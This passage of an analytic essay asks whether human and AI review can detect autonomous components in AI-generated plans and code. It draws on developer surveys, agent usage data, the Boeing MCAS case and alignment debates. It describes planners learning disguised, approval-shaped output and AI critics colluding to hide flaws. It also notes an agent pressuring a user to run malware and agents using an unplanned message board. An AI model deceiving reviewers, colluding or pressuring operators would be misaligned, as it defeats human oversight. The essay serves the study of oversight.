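The companies that build the models face the same shortage of readers. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep pace with Claude. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has placed Anthropic on the third of his steps in AI adoption, where the safeguards are automatic reviews and control over what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions. These remarks come from individuals and don't establish how much of either company's code a person still reads.

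Both companies publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out and how often people have to intervene. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether the staff understand the result. Anthropic classed Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. Under that classification, a person still supervises the work and approves the output, but they can approve a program without understanding it.

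Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the code. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask those responsible to explain what it does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. The staff couldn't use AI to produce their answers. If they failed, the company would have to hold back anything that depended on the work until the staff understood it. Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit alone would make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision did more checking.

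The formula for many small chances also applies to audits, since each one adds to the chance of finding a failure. If the staff don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, the same chance takes 90 audits. Like the earlier table, these figures assume independence. If one in every 1,000 pieces of work contained an autonomous component, a 99% chance of finding one would take about 4,600 audits, even if the auditors recognised every component. Random audits could therefore show an operator that its staff have stopped understanding their code in general, but auditors would probably miss a rare component unless they had some reason to pick the work that contained it.

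## Would operators reject an autonomous component they had noticed?

A reviewer who finds an autonomous component can report it, but the operator may still keep it. One reader of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* predicted in the comments that somebody would run the paperclip script, and could well build a tool that did so "at the press of a button". Programmers were already letting GPT-3, a language model from 2020, type commands into their computers. Veedrac didn't think this mattered much, since GPT-3 was too weak to threaten humanity, and the reader admitted the remark was half a joke.

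Another commenter wondered whether OpenAI would train its models not to write code that calls a model again, even if this made them less useful. Instead, AI companies now advertise tools in which one model starts another.

### Components that people ask for

An operator who notices a subagent in Claude Code has no reason to object, because subagents are part of the product. In June 2025, Simon Willison looked at the messages Claude Code sends to its model and found instructions for launching other agents. By October he had learned that users could get subagents just by asking, as he recounts in *7 posts tagged “sub-agents”*. He told Claude Code to document part of one of his projects and added "Use sub-agents". It started five, which used their tools 84 times in about two minutes, and he was pleased with the result. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents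 to browser tabs, and the company's documentation also describes teams of sessions that Claude starts and supervises.

Autonomous components can therefore be divided into requested, tolerated and unwanted ones. Willison requested his five subagents. A tolerated component is one that nobody requested but that the operator notices and keeps, perhaps because it is useful or would be a nuisance to remove. The online shop's component would be tolerated if the owner discovered it, saw that fewer orders were failing, and left it running. An unwanted component is one that the operator would remove. For example, early versions of a research tool that Anthropic was building started 50 subagents to answer simple questions. The engineers rewrote the instructions to prevent this, but kept the subagents in smaller numbers.

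The code of all three may be identical, since the difference is in what the operator wants. The rejection rate, *q*, therefore depends on which components we count. Suppose operators notice 100 components, 60 of which they requested, and remove 10 of the other 40. Then *q* is 10% if we count every component and 25% if we count only those nobody requested. The second figure is the relevant one for the skeptic's reply, because nobody expects review to remove something the operator requested. But how often operators request components is probably connected to how often they reject unrequested ones, since an operator who requests subagents every day may see nothing odd about one they didn't request.

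### What developers say they approve

No study has measured *q* directly. The nearest evidence is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. These agents often ask for permission before acting. The developers reported how often they approved seven types of action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands, without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type.

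| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Other developers | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such incident or concern | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between the careful code reviewers and the others was not statistically significant, but careful reading may still make a difference. If 67% is right for the other developers, the survey is consistent with a true figure of anywhere from about 45% to 74% for the careful ones. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without looking closely. But many people who say they read code carefully also say they approve actions this way.

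More surprisingly, those who knew of incidents approved actions without close review more often, and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems showed the same pattern for six of the seven types. Telling people what to look for helped them find it in the code review experiments, but the survey provides no evidence that telling people about the dangers of agents makes them refuse more often. The survey can't show, however, whether people learned of incidents before or after they got into the habit of approving actions without close review.

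There is also evidence that developers resist unwanted changes. Of those surveyed, 51% had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. An unrequested autonomous component could be either. 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Wu and colleagues also cite a study of 600 rejected pull requests from agents, which found that unwanted features were one reason for rejection.

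Only 34% had stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may have come up less often, but developers seem to object mainly when an agent departs from the task. If they had asked for a website that stays up, they might not see a self-healing service that consults a model as a departure.

The survey relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues recruited most participants through social media, chiefly LinkedIn, and the rest through a paid survey site, and they don't claim that the sample represents developers in general. A larger problem for estimating *q* is that the survey asked about actions, and someone who approves an action without looking closely may not have noticed anything to reject. Researchers could measure *q* by telling operators that a program contains an autonomous component, explaining what it can do, and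 recording whether they keep it.

### What users do

Claude Code usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between consecutive user messages), compared with 5% for beginners.

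Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. The news site The Decoder was less impressed, and its article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the intervention rate nearly doubles with experience but is still below one turn in ten.

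The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing information or correct it (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Interrupting to correct a detail is a form of supervision and doesn't show that the user objects to having an agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A quarter of sessions began with all permission requests switched off.

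The gap between 3% and 39% is partly due to most actions being routine. But a plan is also much easier to turn down, because nothing has been built yet, there is only one plan to read, and the user can get another by typing a sentence. If that explains some of the gap, operators are more likely to reject an autonomous component they notice in a plan than one they notice in a finished program that already works. The 39% isn't an estimate of *q*, however, because people reject plans for many reasons and may only want a small change.

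Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment doesn't separate testers who never read the command from those who read it and approved it anyway, so the 13.6% corresponds to the product of *p* and *q*. The testers had none of their own work at risk. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automatic check would replace most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at answering them.

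### Who gains and who pays

An operator who keeps a useful component benefits immediately, while any harm is uncertain, may come much later, and may fall on somebody else. Suppose the online shop's component, which sends errors to a model and runs whatever commands come back, saves the shop $24,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $5 million. The shop would pay $500,000 of that, and its customers and other companies would pay the rest. The expected cost of an accident is then $50,000 a year, of which the shop's share is $5,000. Keeping the component makes the shop $19,000 a year better off on average, although it leaves everyone combined $26,000 a year worse off.

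More generally, let *b* be the yearly benefit, *h* the chance of an accident, *L* the total loss and *c* the share of the loss that the operator bears. Keeping the component pays for the operator but costs more than it is worth overall when

*chL* < *b* < *hL*.

This range widens as *c* gets smaller. An operator in this position can understand the component fully and still keep it. Better reviewers would raise *p* in the formula 1 − *pq*, but the component would still get through.

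The person who decides may also have different incentives than the company does. An engineer might get credit for the shop's savings without paying any of the $500,000, or might lose their job over an accident that the company could easily afford.

The benefit is easy to see in practice. Willison mentions that the programmer Armin Ronacher runs Claude Code with all permission requests turned off and says this makes him far more productive. Willison hadn't been brave enough to do the same, but planned to start, using a container to limit the damage. Anthropic says that business customers using its automatic check submit about 25% more pull requests, though those who adopted it may already have been more productive. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers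 who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to agree. One wrote that agents created more work than they saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it".

OpenAI's staff noticed in June 2026 that agents were using the unplanned message board, and let the test continue. Whatever their reasons, stopping the test would have had an immediate downside, while the attack on Hugging Face did not happen until two weeks later.

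### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what these incentives can do in an industry with much stricter review than software. It had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

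The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, more than 20 times on the first. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

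MCAS was a fixed control function, not an agent. It always responded to the same readings in the same way, so anyone with a full description could have worked out what it would do if the sensor failed. An autonomous component would be harder to judge. The case is still useful because people recognised the danger and records show what they did next.

Some of those people were at Boeing. In a simulator, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, but federal guidelines assume a response within four. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the pilot found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't give this information to the FAA and, as Business Jet Traveler points out, the rules didn't require it to. AirInsight (2020), an aviation news site, reports the committee's finding that Boeing either dismissed other internal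 concerns about MCAS or failed to deal with them properly. People had noticed the problem, and the company didn't reject the design.

The FAA's reviewers knew less about MCAS. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting show that staff planned to disguise it outside the company as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and more training.

MCAS also changed during development. The original version was meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't know about the extension when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Like the users of Cline, the group had approved something different from what went into use. In a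 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the group. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

Boeing had strong commercial reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that competition from Airbus's new A320neo pushed Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. A fuller account of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training, so disclosure had a definite, immediate cost, while a crash would have seemed unlikely.

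The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The report also covers only one case and, like the supply-chain records, leaves out any dangerous functions that people noticed and quietly removed.

After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing then changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they show that the nose is too high. The aircraft returned to service with MCAS still installed.

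### When operators are likely to refuse

An operator is more likely to reject a component if they will have to pay for the harm. In the shop example, this means a larger *c*. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less autonomy from AI systems in tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. But liability has this effect only if the operator takes the chance of an accident seriously. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*), and the prospect of such losses didn't stop the company from approving MCAS. Operators of ordinary software usually have much less to lose than an aircraft manufacturer. They will also think an accident less likely after a component has run for a year without trouble, whether or not that is true.

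Operators can more easily reject an autonomous component when something else will do the job. The user in Veedrac's story could buy paperclips from a shop. An operator who doesn't want a model repairing the website can ask for a rule that restarts it, which the AI system that proposed the model can write in minutes. Operators therefore lose little by refusing when the task is bounded. When the task is open-ended, the version without the component may work noticeably worse, and the operator has to accept worse performance every day to avoid a harm that may never happen.

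It also helps if the person who decides isn't responsible for the deadline. The maintainer who rejected the agent's pull request to myNetwork lost nothing by closing it, because nobody was waiting for the change. By contrast, the FAA had delegated some of its checks on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, which the committee found created inherent conflicts of interest. A software company could require approval from somebody outside the team for any change that lets a model choose actions. That person would need the authority to delay a release, as well as an accurate description of the component, which the FAA group didn't have.

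Many operators will prefer to keep a component and restrict it, as Boeing and the regulators eventually did with MCAS. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers were limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. Far fewer developers had all of these safeguards in place; 53% restricted what their agents could access, and 20% kept or checked records of what the agents did.

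## Does review still work when the planner is more capable than the reviewer?

A person could have read the merged Bun code in 63 weeks and understood most of it. More time may not be enough when the planner, the AI system that writes the plan or program, knows things its reviewers don't. The planner may also have learned in training what reviewers like to see, and it could in principle be working against them.

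### Hard, approval-shaped and deceptive plans

People often discuss these possibilities together, although they rest on different assumptions.

A plan can be hard to follow because the task itself is hard. This can happen whenever the planner knows more than the reviewer, or can work out more, even if nobody is trying to mislead the reviewer. For example, an AI system might produce a timetable for 900 nurses using a method the hospital's managers have never heard of. The managers can ask for an explanation, hire a specialist, or try the timetable on one ward.

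An approval-shaped plan comes from a planner that was trained on people's approval of its work, or chosen over rival planners because of that approval. The concept assumes that reviewers keep making the same kinds of mistake, so that there is a pattern to learn, but not that anyone intends to exploit those mistakes. For example, if managers approve almost anything called an "optimiser", a planner trained on their decisions will tend to use the word more often.

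A plan meant to deceive the reviewer requires the most assumptions. The planner must have an aim that the operator would reject, know roughly what the reviewer looks for, and be able to build something that avoids it. It must also keep escaping detection, because one discovery would make the operator suspicious of everything else.

The user in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* easily declined to run the paperclip script, but nothing was trying to change the user's mind. Veedrac points out that declining would be harder if an agent were working to get its code run. This matters most when the plan is deceptive. The Mythos 5 agent put that kind of pressure on Sinan Can Demir and failed, but its code was ordinary malware that he could test himself.

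The code-review experiments come closest to hard plans, but the researchers chose the flaws in advance and didn't adjust them to what earlier participants had missed. The resulting detection rates may therefore be too optimistic for a plan shaped by what reviewers approve, and they are an even worse guide to a deceptive plan.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022, revised in 2025) that people can't inspect the output of a sufficiently powerful AI and determine whether its consequences will be good. Such a system considers options people would never think of, and its output takes effect in a world nobody fully understands. If a plan achieves something people couldn't, it must use some fact they didn't know, so their own knowledge isn't enough to work out all the results.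 Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In his experience of research and development, checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anybody can quickly see whether it works.

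John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubts that checking is generally easier. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that this is his main disagreement with Christiano, because people could safely delegate much more work to AI if solutions were easy to check. One reason for doubt is that knowing what to ask is often the hard part of checking, and it takes expertise the reviewer lacks. For some problems, producing a solution is also clearly easier than checking it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors.

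In the last example, the reviewer could demand the two primes along with the result. Like sending back an unclear program, this works if the author can supply evidence the reviewer can understand.

These arguments are mostly about judging a whole plan, and finding an autonomous component is a narrower task. Yudkowsky's argument is somewhat weaker here because the reviewer doesn't have to predict every consequence. A chemist who receives 400 reaction steps with fixed quantities and temperatures may have no idea what the final substance will do, but can see that no step leaves a decision to a model. Wentworth's worry also matters less, since the reviewer can ask the same question every time: what in this plan will keep choosing its own actions after it starts?

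Narrowing the reviewer's task to finding autonomous components helps Christiano's position less than one might expect. The visitor in Wei's example can confirm that the website works, but neither a visitor nor an ordinary test can confirm that it does nothing else. To rule out an autonomous component, a reviewer has to search the whole program for something that may not be there.

Passing a narrower check is also weaker evidence that a plan is safe. In another part of Veedrac's essay, a model helps its user invent self-replicating machines for a paperclip factory. The user fully controls the machines, so a reviewer looking only for autonomous components might approve the plan. But the machines would kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions.

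Christiano's answer to the search problem is for developers to train some AI systems to raise convincing objections to what other systems propose. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes a similar point about code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a program, but if a model identifies a line and an input that makes it fail, they can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. The same should hold for autonomous components. A reviewer who would never have found the online shop's component could probably understand it within minutes if an AI critic identified the files involved.

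If an AI critic finds no problems, that tells the reviewer only as much as the critic is good at finding them. The critic may also choose not to report a problem it finds. Yudkowsky imagines one AI checking another's design for tiny machines. The designer has hidden code in it for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs, so the critic has a reason to approve the design. Christiano thinks early AI systems will be too messy to make such deals by reading one another's code. He adds that the proposal to use AI critics doesn't depend on what the critic wants, because training can favour systems that raise good objections.

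They agree more about the underlying danger than this exchange suggests. Christiano ends his essay with a list of ten difficulties he takes seriously. In one, an AI tampers with sensors in a way people couldn't recognise even if they examined its proposed actions for a very long time.

### A flaw nobody can find

In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers to a question and a person judges between them. Researchers hoped the honest debater would point the judge to the weak step in the other's argument, so the judge could check a very long argument by reading a small part of it.

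Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested this with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call these obfuscated arguments, and illustrate them with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors although nobody has published them. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the factors exist. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims:

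1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*.

At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without a calculation that no one has yet managed to do. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof. But they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They did this by repeatedly choosing claims that sound reasonable and would be true about half the time if the overall answer were wrong. After enough of these, the argument rests on several false claims, and neither debater knows which they are.

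Some researchers conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or if it would take many flaws to break it. If a 1,000-step argument fails because of one bad step, checking 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 200 bad steps to make the argument fail, the same 20 checks on a failed argument have about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

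A plan that is safe only if none of its 1,000 parts is an autonomous component resembles the fragile argument. But a component is easier to look for than a wrong step in physics, because a search tool can check every part for signs such as a call to a model. The resemblance is more worrying when the component exists only as a combination of parts, like the four in the online shop. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four parts out of 1,000, so a reviewer would instead start with the few parts that can run commands and trace what reaches them. This shortcut fails if many parts can run commands, or if the reviewer can't tell which ones can.

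Even an honest planner can't warn anyone if it combined the parts without recognising what they would do together, just as the debaters can't point to the false claim.

Later theoretical work has tried to design debates that avoid the problem. AISI describes the difficulty as unequal effort, where the dishonest side can use little computation to force the honest side to solve a very hard problem. A proof that new debate rules fix this would still depend on assumptions about the debaters, and researchers disagree about how reassuring such proofs should be.

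### Learning from what reviewers missed

Suppose reviewers see 1,000 plans, 100 of which contain an autonomous component, and they catch and reject 90 of those 100. If the planner then learns from the approved plans, the only autonomous components it learns from are in the ten plans that reviewers missed, so the 90% catch rate no longer predicts how well reviewers will do on its later plans.

Suppose reviewers catch 90 of 100 autonomous components, and a planner then imitates the ten they missed. How far the detection rate falls depends on why they missed those ten. If it was luck, the rate stays at 90%. But suppose 80 of the components were obvious and reviewers caught them all, while the other 20 were disguised and reviewers caught half. The ten they missed were then all disguised, so the planner will produce only disguised components. Even if reviewers are as careful as before, they will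 catch only 50% of them.

Selection also makes autonomous components rarer, because 900 of the 910 approved plans that the planner learns from don't contain one. The middle column below shows what happens if the planner imitates all 910 equally. The last column shows what happens if developers also reward plans for working well, and components help so much that the planner imitates a plan with a component ten times as strongly as one without.

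| | First 1,000 plans | Next 1,000, approval only | Next 1,000, approval and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious components | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguised components | 20 | 11 | 100 |
| Components that get through | 10 | 5 or 6 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% | 50% |

If the planner learns to imitate plans based on approval alone, the operator ends up better off despite the worse detection rate, but if results also count, five times as many autonomous components get through review as at the start. In this example, the operator is worse off once the planner imitates plans with such components more than about 1.8 times as strongly as other plans. The numbers are invented, but developers do want plans that work, and a component that adapts to circumstances may well improve results.

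Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree about this mechanism. Yudkowsky writes that training a system against a detector of dangerous thoughts produces some safer thoughts and some that are harder to detect. Christiano lists the danger that an AI trained on human judgements will learn the errors in them and repeat them in new situations.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that makes a model more likely to give answers people rate highly, can also make its wrong answers harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) used 150 hours of people's time to measure how well they could judge a model's answers before and after this training. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. Some earlier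 studies had used rewards designed to be exploited, but this one used ordinary training practices.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the errors were wrong answers, so neither figure measures how often people today would miss an autonomous component. The study is better evidence that models can produce output that is shaped to win approval without anybody planning it.

An operator could protect the detection rate by keeping reviewers' decisions out of the planner's training, but then the planner wouldn't learn from the problems reviewers correctly found. Most operators don't have this choice, because another company trains the model. They could still occasionally plant a few new kinds of autonomous components and see whether reviewers find them, instead of relying on an old detection rate.

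### What AI help has achieved since

Studies of AI-assisted checking have had encouraging results, but people using it still make many mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with biased beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims after a debate between two AI systems and were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

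*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) ensured that its judges didn't already know the answers, so it is closer to the case of a reviewer who knows less than the planner. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, so they were still wrong about two times in five. Judges who ended up very confident were more often right. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but its statistical test gives no reason to think that this rise was more than chance. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the effect of debate ranged from a clear improvement to a decline.

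*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more positive about weaker judges. It notes that written criticism from a model helps people find flaws in code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. The most relevant study it cites, from 2025, used four games in which a weaker system tried to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the overseen system got stronger. One of the games involved back doors in code, so it is closer to the present question than any of the COVID-19 claims.

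The AI code reviewers mentioned earlier did much better than these debate judges, but nobody had tailored the flaws to get past those reviewers, whereas the judges' questions were chosen to be beyond their knowledge.

A debate judge also knows from the start what is in dispute, while a plan reviewer normally doesn't, because nobody has suggested that the plan contains an autonomous component. An operator could change this by having an AI system argue that every plan contains one and point to the parts responsible. Most of these claims would be false, and reviewers might start to dismiss them. But if the system had to identify the part that makes decisions and what that part can do without approval, a person could often reject a false claim quickly.

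### Accepting only plans a reviewer can follow

More hopefully, a planner that takes approval into account may propose plainer plans. A plan that operators refuse achieves nothing, so a planner that aims for results has a reason to propose one they will accept.

Suppose a complicated plan would be worth 100 to the planner if carried out, but operators approve such plans only 30% of the time, so proposing it is worth 30 on average. A plain plan worth 60 that they approve 90% of the time is worth 54, so the planner does better with the plain one. The planner could also disguise the complicated plan, but that would be better than the plain plan only if operators approved the disguised plan more than 54% of the time. In this example, the plain plan is therefore the better choice if review catches more than 46% of disguised plans. A lower rate would be enough if operators stopped using a planner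 they had caught. Review could therefore discourage disguise even if it missed many disguised plans, provided that the planner, or the training that shaped it, responds to the average result.

The operator can go further and refuse every plan that the reviewer can't follow. Yudkowsky argues that this rule would exclude the plans that make powerful AI worth having. If people can understand all the effects of an AI's actions in a field in advance, he says, then the AI is much weaker than people in that field.

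But he is talking about understanding every effect. To keep out autonomous components, a reviewer only needs to be able to identify what each part of the plan can do without further approval. The chemist's 400 steps might pass this test. Many plans that adapt as they are carried out would fail it, and the operator would have to give up any added benefit from those plans.

The rule will sometimes cost little. For example, a delivery company might spend $2 million a year on fuel. A component that replans the routes every few minutes might save 12%, or $240,000, while a fixed timetable that any dispatcher can read might save 9%, or $180,000. The rule then costs $60,000 a year, which is worth paying if the component would have had a 1% yearly chance of causing more than $6 million in damage. As with the online shop, the component's extra saving is easier to see than its risk, and the rule will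 look even worse if a competitor accepts the component and cuts its prices.

The rule also depends on reviewers knowing when they have understood something. If a planner was trained to win approval, its plans may feel clear because training rewarded plans that felt clear. Reviewers can test their understanding by predicting what the program will do in several unusual situations and then running it in isolation. Wrong predictions would show that they hadn't understood the plan, but correct ones would be weaker evidence of understanding if the program could detect the test.

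Reviewers should apply the rule to the plan itself. A capable planner could summarise thousands of commands and emails as "improve supplier relations". A reviewer who read only that summary would be no better placed than the model that trusted the comments in the puzzle experiment.

Even a short plan in plain English can leave the important decisions for later. "Each morning, ask the model what to change and do it" is easy to follow, and searching the company's software won't reveal an autonomous component. But if the staff carry out every answer without considering it, the model is choosing the actions and the staff are doing what a software loop would otherwise do.
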